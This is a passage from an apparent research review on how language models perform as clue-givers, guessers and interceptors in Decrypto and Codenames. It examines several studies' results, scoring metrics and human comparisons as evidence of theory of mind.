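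The measure of awareness could miss cases where a model inferred that the stories were shared. GPT-5's developer provides only a summary of its reasoning, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that even a full record may not reflect how a model reached its answer. GPT-5's behavior supports what the summaries suggest, since its use of the stories fell along with the signs of awareness. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written reasoning is almost the only evidence that it didn't know the stories were shared, because it used them nearly as often as when it had been told they were.

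## Decrypto, in which an interceptor learns from past clues

In Decrypto, unlike in Attuned, the opponents know more every round, because the keywords never change and each round adds three clues to the list they can consult. A sender therefore has to consider how a clue will look next to all the earlier ones.

Lupu and colleagues published their version of the game in June 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. A sender and a guesser play against an interceptor, who never gives clues. The pair try to get through eight turns with at most one miscommunication and one interception. Language models, people and simple programs can play the three roles in any combination. Each clue is one or two words and must refer to the meaning of a keyword, not to its spelling or sound.

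### One turn of the game

Another example uses the keywords from the "fusion" problem: "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered 1 to 4. The codes on the first two turns were 1-4-2 and 3-1-4, so the interceptor begins the third turn with this list:

| Keyword | Past clues |
|---|---|
| 1 | sun, fame |
| 2 | tempo |
| 3 | lightning |
| 4 | wing, turbulence |

The new code is 2-3-4, and the sender gives the clues "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The guesser can see the keywords and names the code correctly. The interceptor has never seen the keyword "thunder", but "Zeus" fits the earlier clue "lightning", and "takeoff" fits the earlier clues "wing" and "turbulence". That leaves 1 or 2 for "bass". The interceptor chooses 1 and guesses 1-3-4, so the interception fails by one digit. All three players then learn the code and both guesses. The list for keyword 2 becomes "tempo, bass", which makes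 it much easier to see that the keyword relates to music.

On the next turn, the clues are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC", and the code is 4-1-3. "Two" refers to the two dimensions of a geometric plane. "Clone" leads to "star" because programmers can clone or star a project on the website GitHub. "AC/DC" is the band that recorded the song "Thunderstruck". None of these clues resembles the earlier clues for its keyword. "AC/DC" may mislead the interceptor, because a rock band seems to belong with "tempo" and "bass".

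Lupu and colleagues wrote these three clues for readers of their paper, whom they expected to know some geometry and to have used GitHub. They also foresaw that other readers might connect "clone" with the clone troopers of *Star Wars*, which leads to the same answer. A guesser who knew neither GitHub nor the films probably couldn't work out the answer.

### How past clues give the keywords away

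On the first turn, the interceptor's random guess has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being right. This version counts these lucky interceptions, but the official rules don't.

Codes never repeat within a game, so a random guess becomes slightly more likely to be right each turn, and by the eighth turn only 17 codes remain. But an interceptor who ignored the clues and picked at random from the remaining codes would make two interceptions in only about 6% of games lasting all eight turns. Almost all of an interceptor's success must therefore come from the clues.

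By the eighth turn the list contains 21 clues, about five for each keyword. The interceptor only needs to work out which past clues a new one resembles, and can do this without knowing the keywords. In one game the sender, a small open model called Llama 3.1 8B, had already used "steed", "charger" and "mount" for "horse", and "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" for "house". The interceptor, GPT-4o, had made one interception and needed one more to win. The sender's next clues for these keywords were "beast" and "shelter".

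In its written reasoning, the model went through the past clues for each keyword and looked for a new but related word. A sender using this method can still repeat the meaning of an earlier clue in different words. "Techno" would have been a safer clue for "house", because house is also a style of dance music.

The larger Llama 3.1 70B did check whether its clues were too easy. For "honey", "population" and "equipment", it first proposed "bee", "nation" and "toolkit", then replaced them with "nectar", "community" and "hardware" to be more subtle. The past clues for the last two keywords were "city" and "machine", so the revised clues were still easy to match.

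Some senders even repeated words. Llama 3.1 8B used "night" three times for one keyword, and on the eighth turn of the same game, all three of its clues were already on the list of past clues. The interceptor, a copy of the same model, matched each clue to the right number but wrote the numbers in ascending order, 1-2-4 instead of 4-2-1. A correct answer would have been its second interception. The sender's team won because of this mistake, which shows that a weak interceptor can make bad clues look safe.

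### Why game length says more than the win rate

Lupu and colleagues count miscommunications and interceptions separately, and use the average number of turns per game as an overall measure. Model teams lose nearly all their games against most interceptors, so poor and terrible teams have similar win rates.

The effect of better clues can be much easier to detect in the length of games than in the win rate. Suppose a team never miscommunicates, and the interceptor has the same chance of success on every turn. If that chance is 60%, the average game lasts 3.3 turns and the team wins 0.9% of the time. If better clues reduce it to 50%, the average game lasts 3.9 turns and the team wins 3.5% of the time. In a set of 32 games, the size that Lupu and colleagues used, the team with better clues would win about one and the other team would usually win none.

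Game length has drawbacks too. A team that loses on the eighth turn has the same game length as one that wins, so the measure becomes less informative as teams improve. It also doesn't show whether games ended because the guesser was confused or the interceptor was well informed. And it depends heavily on who the interceptor is.

### Players that only compare words

For comparison, Lupu and colleagues built players that use word embeddings instead of a language model. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so a program can calculate how closely two words are related. One kind of player used GloVe, an embedding trained on web pages, and the other used Word2Vec, trained on Google News.

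The sender starts from a list of 5,696 common nouns. For each digit of the code, it finds the K nouns most similar to that digit's keyword, discards any that are closer to another keyword, and picks one of the rest at random. It cannot reuse a clue, but past clues do not otherwise affect its choice. The guesser assigns each clue to the most similar keyword. The interceptor averages the numbers that represent the past clues for each keyword and looks for the best overall match between these averages and the new clues.

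If the sender and guesser use the same embedding, they can't misunderstand each other, because the sender discards every clue the guesser would assign to the wrong keyword. Increasing K then makes the clues harder to intercept without making the guesser more likely to err. Lupu and colleagues describe such a pair as sharing a perfect theory of mind, but the players succeed because they use the same embedding, and neither represents anything about the other.

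The method fails when the sender and guesser use different embeddings. When K is 50, a GloVe sender may choose "oil" as a clue for "fire" because it is the fiftieth most similar noun on its list, but for a Word2Vec guesser, "oil" isn't among the thousand most similar. When K was above 128, most games between a GloVe player and a Word2Vec player ended in miscommunication. Misunderstandings also became more common when a language model guessed from the embedding players' clues.

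At a K of 16, which Lupu and colleagues used in their other experiments, the clues were obvious enough for the two kinds of player to cooperate. Only 1% of games ended in miscommunication when Word2Vec gave the clues to GloVe, and 8% when the roles were reversed. Since even badly matched partners do well on obvious clues, subtle clues are a better test of whether partners understand each other.

### Language models against each other

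Four language models played full games in every role: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In this table, the sender and guesser are copies of the same player. The figures are average turns per game against four different interceptors, from three runs of 32 games.

| Team | Against Word2Vec | Against Llama 8B | Against Llama 70B | Against GPT-4o |
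|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 4.34 | 7.00 | 6.03 | 4.66 |
| GloVe | 4.45 | 7.28 | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Llama 8B | 4.25 | 5.17 | 3.80 | 3.46 |
| Llama 70B | 4.33 | 5.93 | 4.01 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 4.46 | 5.77 | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 4.70 | 5.77 | 4.33 | 3.94 |

Against GPT-4o as the interceptor, the two Llama teams and the GPT-4o team won none of their 288 games. Against Llama 70B, these three teams won between 1% and 4% of their games, while the embedding teams won 15%.

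The model teams lost almost entirely through interceptions. Against Llama 70B, 89% to 98% of their games ended that way. When both partners were language models, at most 4% of games ended in miscommunication, except with Llama 8B as the guesser, when 10% to 25% did. The senders were therefore easy to understand, both for their partners and for the interceptor. Models showed the same fault in Dixit.

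The Word2Vec interceptor gives even clearer evidence that the clues were easy to exploit. It only averages numbers and doesn't model the sender's intentions, but it ended between 88% and 100% of the model teams' games with a second interception.

The embedding teams lasted longer than the model teams against language-model interceptors, but against the Word2Vec interceptor, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o teams lasted slightly longer than either embedding team. This is presumably because an interceptor that measures similarity much as the sender does is good at working out the code from the sender's clues. Lupu and colleagues write that the embedding teams outperformed the models across the board, which these results don't quite support. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they make the narrower claim that models lag behind "on key game metrics".

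The best evidence that the senders were the teams' main weakness comes from mixed teams. When a copy of itself gave the clues, GPT-4o lasted 4.00 turns as the guesser against Llama 70B. With the Word2Vec sender, which picks randomly from a short list of similar nouns, it lasted 4.79 turns, although 34% of those games ended in miscommunication. The other three language models didn't clearly benefit from switching senders, because they misunderstood the Word2Vec clues more often.

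Models generally did no better when teamed with a copy of themselves than with a different model. Senders gave such plain clues that they made little use of a copy's potential advantage, which is that a sender could predict its associations very well and choose clues that only it would understand. Copies also didn't always interpret a clue in the same way. In one game between three copies of Llama 8B, the keywords included "mother" and "cell". The sender gave "biology" as the clue for "cell", but the guesser matched it to "mother".

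### Whether the prompt is to blame

A badly worded prompt can make a capable model play badly. To check for this, Lupu and colleagues wrote five versions of each part of the sender and guesser prompts, which gave 625 combinations. They ran three sets of 32 games with each combination for Llama 8B and Llama 70B, again with Llama 70B as the interceptor. Changing the wording made little difference to how long games lasted, and model size mattered more. Poor wording is therefore unlikely to explain why these two models did badly, but GPT-4o and the reasoning models might have responded differently to the changes.

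The models may also have been literal partly because they imitated an example in the prompt. The standard instructions for the sender include a worked example in which the past clue for "hat" is "top" and the past clue for "fire" is "heat". The sender in the example reasons that the new clues should be different but still related, and gives "cap" and "flame". An interceptor can match such clues to the past ones. The models' written reasoning about "horse" and "house" followed the example almost word for word.

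The paper doesn't include the other versions of the instructions, so it isn't clear whether all of them contained a similar example. Comparing the standard prompt with one that has no example, or one that has good clues, would show how much the example matters. The example can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the study read the same instructions and lasted much longer, though people are probably less inclined to copy a worked example so closely.

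### Ten human games

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 70B. The partners took turns at the same computer, and a researcher stayed in the room to make sure nobody peeked or talked. A game counted as lost after two interceptions, but the players continued to the eighth turn so that the researchers could collect more clues.

The human teams won four of the ten games and lasted 6.90 turns on average. GPT-4o teams won 4% of their games against the same interceptor and lasted about four turns. With only ten games, the true win rate of such human players could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. But a team with a 4% chance of winning each game would win four or more out of ten only about once in 2,000 times, so luck doesn't explain the gap between people and GPT-4o. The human teams' advantage over the embedding teams, which won 15%, is less certain.

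People also lost in a different way. The human teams had 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions across the ten games, whereas the model teams nearly always lost through interceptions. A sender who gives riskier clues should expect some misunderstandings but fewer interceptions, and this tradeoff seems to have helped the human teams.

The researchers then replayed the recorded games, replacing either the interceptor or the human guesser. They kept the human clues and the remaining player's guesses. The table gives averages over three replays of the ten games. A team can have at most 20 miscommunications in ten games, because each game ends at the second one.

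| Replacement player | Interceptions, as interceptor | Human team's win rate | Miscommunications, as guesser | Mixed team's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 8.0 | 40% | 20.0 | 0% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% | 20.0 | 0% |
| Llama 8B | 6.3 | 47% | 20.0 | 0% |
| ExploreToM-8B | 4.0 | 43% | 20.0 | 0% |
| Llama 70B | 8.3 | 47% | 18.7 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% | 17.3 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 10.7 | 30% | 19.7 | 0% |
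| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% | 18.7 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0 | 20% | 12.7 | 17% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 were the strongest interceptors. Human teams would have won 20% of their games against either one. (The paper's text gives 33% for the strongest interceptors, which doesn't match its results table.) GloVe also held the human teams to 20%, though it made far fewer interceptions. A 20% win rate here is only two games, so win rates can't rank the interceptors reliably.

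The human teams could not have won much more than half of their games against any interceptor. ExploreToM-8B made only four interceptions on average, enough to decide at most two games, yet the human teams still lost nearly six of the ten. The human partners must therefore have misunderstood each other twice in at least four games. They were novices, and a skilled pair might do much better.

### Guessing from people's clues

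The models did much worse as guessers. Every replacement except Claude misunderstood the human clues at least 17 times out of a possible 20, while the original human players did so 11 times. The mixed teams won at most two of 30 replayed games, with win rates from 0% to 7%.

Claude was much closer to the human guessers than its win rate suggests. It had 12.7 miscommunications to their 11, and its games lasted 6.57 turns on average to their 6.90. But it won 17% of its games, compared with their 40%. A team that has already misunderstood one set of clues loses the game if it misunderstands another, so one or two extra errors in ten games can turn several wins into losses. With so few games, the evidence that Claude was worse than people at reading these clues is weak, though it is strong for the other models.

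In WavelengthEval, by contrast, several models no stronger than these guessed from human clues about as accurately as people did. One difference is that those clues were written for strangers, and the researchers had picked the clearest of six. Decrypto clues are deliberately indirect. In a sample game from Lupu and colleagues, the sender uses "GitHub" for the keyword "issue", since programmers report problems there as issues, and "shampoo" for "condition", since shampoo is paired with conditioner.

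The human senders also knew who they were writing for, since their partner was in the same room. The models had to guess from those clues with no information about who had written them. The clues in a replay are also fixed, whereas in a live game, a sender who saw the guesser miss a reference to GitHub would probably avoid programming for the rest of the game. The replays therefore measure how well a model interprets clues that one person wrote for another, and a model might do better in a live game with a person.

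Success with other models did not reliably predict success with human clues. DeepSeek-R1 32B had the longest games of any language model when it played with a copy of itself, but it misunderstood people more often than Llama 70B and GPT-4o did. The gap was widest for the embedding players, which never misunderstood a partner with the same embedding but misunderstood human clues twice in every game.

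Training on theory-of-mind stories didn't help either. ExploreToM-8B is a version of Llama 8B that other researchers fine-tuned on such stories. It made fewer interceptions than the original model, and its games as the guesser were shorter, at 2.53 turns compared with 3.00. The difference in interceptions could easily be due to chance, so the training may not have made the model worse, but there is no sign that what it learned carried over to the game.

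The replays don't test how well a person guesses from a model's clues, because new clues need new human guesses, which a recorded game can't supply. No person played the interceptor either. The study therefore shows that most of these models had trouble understanding people, but not whether people would have trouble understanding them. Because the models' clues were so literal, people might well have found them easy, and a human interceptor might have too.

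### What newer models might change

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most recent model in these games, dates from early 2025 and was already far better than GPT-4o at reading human clues. Current models may well match or beat novice human guessers. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were also clearly better interceptors than the older models, and further improvement would make it harder for any sender to avoid interception.

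It is less clear how much senders have improved. The full-game results for language models as senders cover only the two Llama models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 32B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 gave clues only in separate tests of what models believe about the other players. In the printed examples, the keywords were "hill", "marriage" and "material". On the first turn, Claude gave "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric", and o1 gave "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". Such clues are harmless on the first turn, when the interceptor has no earlier clues to compare them with, but the interceptor can learn a great deal from them for the rest of the game. These few examples can't show how either model would play on later turns.

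Published Decrypto results for newer models are hard to find, although Lupu and colleagues have put the code on GitHub and a full set of 96 games with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles cost only about $30. New games with people would take more effort but would be more useful than further games between models. A useful experiment would have current models give clues to people, against a strong interceptor, and count miscommunications as well as interceptions. Counting miscommunications would help researchers tell whether a model's games had become longer only because its clues were more obscure.

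## Codenames, in which one clue must cover several words

A Codenames sender has no eavesdropper to worry about, but has to make each clue cover several words. The starting team has nine words to find. Finding them one per clue takes nine turns, and the opponents, who have eight words, will probably finish first. A clue for three words saves two turns if it works. But the third word usually fits the clue least well, so the guesser may instead pick one of the opponents' words or the assassin.

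*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reduces the game to six words, of which three are targets and three are decoys. The guesser chooses up to three words, gaining a point for each target and losing a point for each decoy, so another guess is worth making whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the full game, the decision also depends on how close each team is to winning.

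Suppose the sender's team has "attic", "roof" and "beam" left, the opponents have "couch" and "lemon", and the assassin is "furnace". The sender's clue is "home", and the teammate is sure to pick "attic" and "roof" first. If the sender asks for two words, the teammate stops there. If the sender asks for three, the teammate has a 60% chance of picking "beam", which wins the game, a 30% chance of picking "couch" and a 10% chance of picking "furnace". (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

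After "home, 2", the sender can give an easy clue for "beam" on the team's next turn, so the team wins unless the opponents first find both of their words, "couch" and "lemon". Few clues link those two, so suppose the opponents manage it 30% of the time, which means the team wins 70% of the time. With "home, 3", the team wins at once 60% of the time. Another 30% of the time, the teammate picks "couch", and the opponents then need only "lemon". If they find it 90% of the time, the team still has a 10% chance of winning, which adds 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points, for a total of 63%.

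If "nightstand" replaces "lemon", the opponents can use the clue "furniture" for both of their words, so we can assume they finish 80% of the time.

| Opponents' last words | They finish next turn | Team wins with "home, 2" | Team wins with "home, 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, lemon | 30% | 70% | 63% |
| Couch, nightstand | 80% | 20% | 63% |

The sender predicts the same thing about the teammate in both cases, but should ask for two words in one case and three in the other.

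### Racing a programmed opponent

When two teams of language models play each other, a win depends on how good the other team is. Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, replaced the other team with a program that uncovers a fixed number of its own words each turn and never makes a mistake. The sender and guesser were copies of the same model. The sender also had to list the words its clue was meant to cover, and the guesser didn't see this list.

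The 14 models played 130 boards in 13 sets of ten. Each set changed one thing, such as the number of assassins, the kind of words or the speed of the opponent. The opponent uncovered one word a turn unless its speed was being varied. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, won 49.2% of its games. The table shows four of the seven models that Hakimov and colleagues compared in detail. Its percentages leave out games that stopped because of a format error, so each covers at most ten games.

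| Boards | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's words share categories | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Categories split between the teams | 20% | 20% | 10% | 29% |
| No assassin | 70% | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Five assassins | 20% | 30% | 38% | 10% |
| Opponent uncovers no words | 80% | 57% | 78% | 63% |
| Opponent uncovers one word a turn | 50% | 40% | 33% | 80% |
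| Opponent uncovers two words a turn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

All seven models won every game they completed on the easy category boards. On one of these boards, the team's words included "mule", "cheetah", "guppy" and "carp", so the clue "animal" covered all four. On the hard category boards, words from the same category were split between the two teams, and some were neutral or the assassin. A clue like "animal" would lead the guesser to the wrong words, so the sender had to find one that fit only its own team's animals. No model won more than 30% of these games. The models could follow the rules and use obvious associations, but they had trouble when a clue also fit words the team had to avoid.

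The fastest opponent is hard to beat, so a score of zero against it is less bad than it looks. It uncovers two words a turn and finishes its eight words in four turns, so the model's team has to find nine words in four turns, or 2.25 a turn. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.2 across all the boards and was the only one of the seven models to win any of these games. The others averaged between 1.6 and 1.9. Hakimov and colleagues consider two words a turn a reasonable pace for people, but a team that found exactly two each turn would need five turns and lose to this opponent.

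The usual opponent gave the models eight turns, so they had to find just over one word a turn to win. Even GPT-4o, at 1.6 words a turn, was fast enough on average, yet most models still lost most often by being too slow. A team with a fast enough average can still lose games in which it finds the easy words quickly and then gets stuck on the rest. A guesser who uncovers one of the opponent's words by mistake also leaves the opponent with one fewer to find.

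In two games on the same board of abstract words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won and o3-mini lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found its nine words in seven turns, with clues such as "divine" for "afterworld" and "ungodliness". o3-mini found words at a faster rate, seven in five turns, but its clue "beyond", meant for "afterworld", "existentialism" and "imposition", led the guesser to pick "extent" and "endlessness", which belonged to the opponent. According to Hakimov and colleagues, o3-mini uncovered half of the opponent's words by mistake.

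The games in which the opponent did nothing are a better test of accuracy, because the sender had time to give nine safe clues for one word each. A team could lose only by uncovering the assassin or all of the opponent's words, yet the seven models still lost between 20% and 43% of these games. Some of those losses may come from senders that played as if they were racing, since a clue worth the risk in a race is often too ambitious when there is no hurry.

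Senders didn't seem to become cautious enough when the danger was obvious, either. DeepSeek-R1 won 88% of its games without an assassin and 10% with five. Across all boards, it aimed at three words a turn, and it was the only model that lost more often by hitting an assassin than by running out of time. GPT-4o aimed at 1.8 words a turn and had the best result with five assassins, though only three wins in eight games.

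### A headline score that treats format errors as losses

Hakimov and colleagues rank the models by multiplying two percentages. One is the share of games a model played to the end without a format error, and the other is the share of those games that it won:

score = (games completed / all games) × (games won / games completed)

The number of games completed cancels out, leaving wins as a share of all 130 games. A game that stopped because of a format error therefore counts the same as a loss.

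| Model | Completed | Won, of those completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 49.2% | 49.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.8% | 50.0% | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 48.4% | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4% | 53.2% | 45.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 won the largest share of the games it completed but failed to complete 19 others, mostly because it left out a label such as "CLUE:" before its answer. If it had completed those games and won them at the same rate, it would have ranked first. The four models' results are close enough that chance could also have changed their order.

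Format errors matter more further down the ranking. Qwen2-72B completed only 58.5% of its games, largely because its guesser kept choosing the clue itself, which is never on the board. It won 35.5% of the games it completed, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 39.2%, but its score was 20.8 to Gemini's 37.7. A program that can't follow the format is a failure for anyone who wants a working system, but the win rate in completed games is better for studying theory of mind, although it is based on fewer and perhaps easier games.

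### Changing the partner

A model that plays with a copy of itself may succeed because the two have the same associations. Stephenson and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Games*, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B play in every combination of sender and guesser. Each combination played 100 games with no opposing team. A team's score was the number of turns it took to find its nine words, or 25 if it hit the assassin, so lower was better.

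The researchers also tested players that use the word embeddings GloVe and Word2Vec, like those in the Decrypto study. The table averages the results of Stephenson and colleagues by type of pair and leaves out a third embedding player, which combined the other two.

| Pair | Average score | Games lost to the assassin |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a language model | 10.5 | 15% |
| Two different language models | 10.9 | 17% |
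| Two copies of an embedding player | 6.0 | 0% |
| GloVe with Word2Vec | 12.3 | 23% |

When paired with copies of themselves, the embedding players never hit the assassin or an opponent's word in 200 games, and no language model did as well. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 8.4 and lost 13% of its games with a copy of itself. But when GloVe and Word2Vec played with each other, they hit the assassin in 23% of games and needed about 8.5 turns in the rest, compared with 6 for matching pairs. Their average score was worse than that of most pairs of language models, which did hardly any worse when they changed partners.

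These results don't establish that language models adapt to their partners, because the four models learned from much of the same text and may not be very different partners. The word embeddings GloVe and Word2Vec differ far more from each other in which words they treat as related. Language models and embedding players never shared a team, because the embedding players couldn't interpret clues outside their vocabulary. For example, o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts, 3" for "school", "spell" and "lion", and its teammate, another copy of o1-preview, guessed all three.

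The results by pairing show that a sender's success depends on how bold its guesser is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave clues for two words on average, compared with GPT-4o's 1.5. Claude's team hit the assassin in 30% of games when GPT-4o guessed, but in only 18% when Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Gemini was more cautious, stopping early on 18% of turns. In games it won, Claude's team was faster with GPT-4o than with Gemini, averaging 6.9 turns to 7.4. But its overall score, where lower is better, was much worse, at 12.3 to 10.6, because every loss counted as 25.

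Under the full rules, with two teams, hitting the assassin is no worse than losing in any other way. Stephenson and colleagues reported that Claude, the worst sender in the one-team game, became the strongest player, and suggested that slightly riskier play pays off against an opponent, but their results support this only weakly. Claude had the highest win rate when its team went first, at 57%, but GPT-4o had the highest when its team went second, at 59%. Over both positions, GPT-4o, the more cautious sender, won 54.9% of its games and Claude, the bolder one, won 53.5%. In 200 games against each other, GPT-4o won 102.

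Some mistakes in these games look like failures to predict the guesser. GPT-4o gave "picnic, 2" when its team had "plate", "trunk" and "beach" left. Its partner picked "plate" and then "jam", which wasn't one of the team's words. Llama 3.1 gave "spark, 2" when "bolt" was the assassin. According to Stephenson and colleagues, clue-givers often chose a clue that fit one word well and neglected the others.

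Guessers made a different mistake with the number, picking more words than it indicated. In one game, the sender's clue was "wizard, 1", almost certainly for "staff". The guesser picked "staff" and then "hood", which belonged to the opponents. A hood suits a wizard, but the sender would have given the number 2 if the clue had covered both words. Guessers in the o1-preview and o1-mini teams did this on 14% and 16% of turns, respectively. People usually go past the number only when they notice a connection they missed on an earlier turn.

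### A contest full of illegal clues

Every model in those experiments had a second chance after an invalid clue, but in the 2025 NeurIPS contest described in *MINDGAMES*, a clue that gave away a word on the board ended the game at once. In the first stage, 85.4% of 5,603 Codenames games ended in an error, nearly always an illegal clue. Teams then revised their agents for the final stage, in which illegal clues ended 339 of 879 games (38.6%).

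Illegal endings make the rankings hard to interpret. A team called In2AI came first across three different games in the contest's division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Its agent played 69 games of Codenames in the final stage and won 39. It caused an illegal ending in four games, and other players caused one in 34. The other 31 games, or 45%, were free of errors.

The organizers say opponents' errors ended the 34 games, but they probably also counted errors by In2AI's own partners. If the other team had been at fault in all 34, In2AI would have won all of them and only 5 of its 31 clean games. The same calculation gives all five ranked agents in the division poor records in clean games, which is unlikely because they were largely playing one another. A player's result often depended on whether another player, apparently sometimes its own teammate, broke a rule.

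The STARS team's agent wrote code to filter out bad clues before choosing one, but it still caused illegal endings in 17 of its 69 games, the most of the top three. In2AI instead used a checker during training. Its model, based on Qwen3-8B, lost reward for breaking the format or the rules, and each clue earned credit according to the guesses that followed. If the guesser's answer was unreadable, In2AI left the clue out of training because it couldn't tell whether the clue was good.

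In2AI also entered its 8-billion-parameter model in the division with no size limit, where it finished ahead of a version of GPT-5 that another team, RLGaming, had prompted for each game. The final scores were 38.0 and 37.1. This is an impressive result for a small model, but it owes nothing to Codenames. The other two games were Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The scores match the averages of the two agents' skill ratings in the three games:

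| Agent | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI (8B, trained) | 44.5 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 |
| RLGaming (GPT-5, prompted) | 46.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

In2AI's overall lead came entirely from the prisoner's dilemma. In Codenames, GPT-5 won 68% of its 75 games and the In2AI model won 64% of its 53, a difference well within the margin of error. Illegal clues ended so many games that these win rates don't show which model gives better clues.

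For another entry, Team GB built a network with only 6.8 million parameters and trained it partly on the choices of larger language models. In the team's own tests, this raised its Codenames win rate from 44.8% to 52.9% and reduced losses to the assassin from 12.6% to 6.9%. The drop in assassin losses could account for most of the higher win rate.

### What a win says about predicting a teammate

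The embedding players are the best reason not to treat a high win rate as evidence of theory of mind. Two copies of GloVe won all 100 of their one-team games simply because they shared an embedding, as in Decrypto. Their clues would often baffle a person. Stephenson and colleagues give the examples of "Perry, 2" for "Mexico" and "berry", and "deer, 3" for "buck", "bear" and "robin".

A language model can also benefit when its teammate is a copy with the same habits. On one of Hakimov and colleagues' easy boards, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave the clue "wood" for "attic", "beam", "roof" and "carp". A carp is a fish, but the clue was apparently based on "carpenter", and the copy picked "carp". A person might well have missed that link. None of these three studies had people guess from the models' clues, so their win rates don't show how well a model predicts a human teammate.

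Training can tie a sender even more closely to one guesser. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three small Qwen3 models on a version of Codenames without an assassin or neutral words. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed from each clue, and the reward was

share of targets found − share of non-targets picked − share of guesses not on the board

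On a board with four targets and four non-targets, two correct guesses earn 0.5. A third guess raises the reward to 0.75 if it is right and lowers it to 0.25 if it is wrong. The model therefore learns to give clues that Gemini will understand, and another guesser may have different associations. Deshpande and colleagues were mainly interested in creativity. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on eight of ten creativity benchmarks, but these don't test whether its clues would suit a new partner.

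A low win rate is just as ambiguous, because a team can lose through format errors, illegal clues, slow play or a bad gamble. In two-team games, one side's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate would stay at 50% even if every model became twice as good at predicting its partner. Playing against a programmed opponent avoids this problem. Changing partners while keeping the same boards can show how much a team relies on shared habits. Some Codenames programs try to learn a new partner's associations as they play.

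Researchers could measure the sender's predictions more directly by comparing the words it intended with the words its guesser found. In the two games with abstract words, Claude's clues were aimed at 13 words, counting repeats, and the guesser found nine of them (69%) on the turn the sender intended. For o3-mini, the guesser found seven of 15 (47%). These rates don't depend on the opponent's speed.

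The lists of intended words aren't always reliable predictions of what the guesser will pick, though. Claude listed "probability" as a target for the clues "clever" and "peak", which have little to do with that word, and the guesser ignored it both times. A sender can also raise its success rate by targeting only one word per clue, so a fair comparison would require every sender to target the same number of words.

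These models are old by now. The newest ones Hakimov and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and GPT-5, the strongest in the contest, came out that August. The leaderboard of clembench, the framework behind the 130 boards, still adds new models, but its overall score combines several games, so a newer model's higher score could come from better Codenames clues, another game or fewer format errors.

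## Fitting clues to a particular teammate

A sender who does well with a new partner may have adapted to that partner, or may give clues that anyone would understand. A stricter test checks whether the sender gives different clues to different teammates, and whether those clues work better for the teammate they were meant for. For example, a sender could write one set of clues for Ana and another for Ben, covering the same targets, and both people could then guess from both sets.

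| | Ana finds the target | Ben finds the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clues written for Ana | 80% | 50% |
| Clues written for Ben | 60% | 70% |

Ana and Ben average 75% on the clues written for them and 55% on the clues written for each other, so fitting the clues to the person adds 20 percentage points. If a sender gave them both the same excellent clues, they might score 90% in all four cells, but the difference would be zero. Swapping the clues also cancels out any advantage Ana has as a guesser and any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

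The sender also has to find out what Ana and Ben are like. In the games with shared stories, the prompt usually told the sender what its partner knew, but a Codenames player with a new teammate has to learn this from the teammate's guesses.

### How much people's backgrounds matter

For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (2023), Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues collected 794 games of a cooperative version of Codenames in which two players take turns giving each other clues. The 153 players, all crowd workers, answered surveys about their background, personality, and political and moral views. The researchers used 100 abstract words with several meanings to bring out differences in interpretation. In their example, one player gives the clue "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the other thinks of a slip of paper and picks "receipt" and "check".

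The researchers trained small language models to predict the players' choices, with and without the survey answers. The answers helped a little, raising the best model's overlap with the players' clues from 23.9 to 26.5 points out of 100 and with their guesses from 65.0 to 67.3.

The answers helped more in predicting whether a guesser would find the intended word. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.50, the model RoBERTa improved from 0.57 to 0.67 with the players' personality scores. With only their age, country of origin and whether English was their native language, it scored 0.55. A longer demographic survey raised the score to 0.63. These results are stronger evidence that individual differences matter than that nationality matters.

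Even the personality result could have come from the model learning which guessers were good at the game. Shaikh and colleagues tested the model only on clue-givers it had not trained on, but they describe no such rule for guessers, and five personality scores may be enough to identify one of 153 people.

When given the survey answers, the models sometimes gave more specific clues, such as "cricket" instead of "game" for "match", and "wrestler" instead of "funeral" for "undertaker". In a sample of 100 clues, 43 were the same with or without the answers. The study didn't have anyone guess from the models' clues, so it doesn't show whether the more specific ones would have worked better for their intended teammates.

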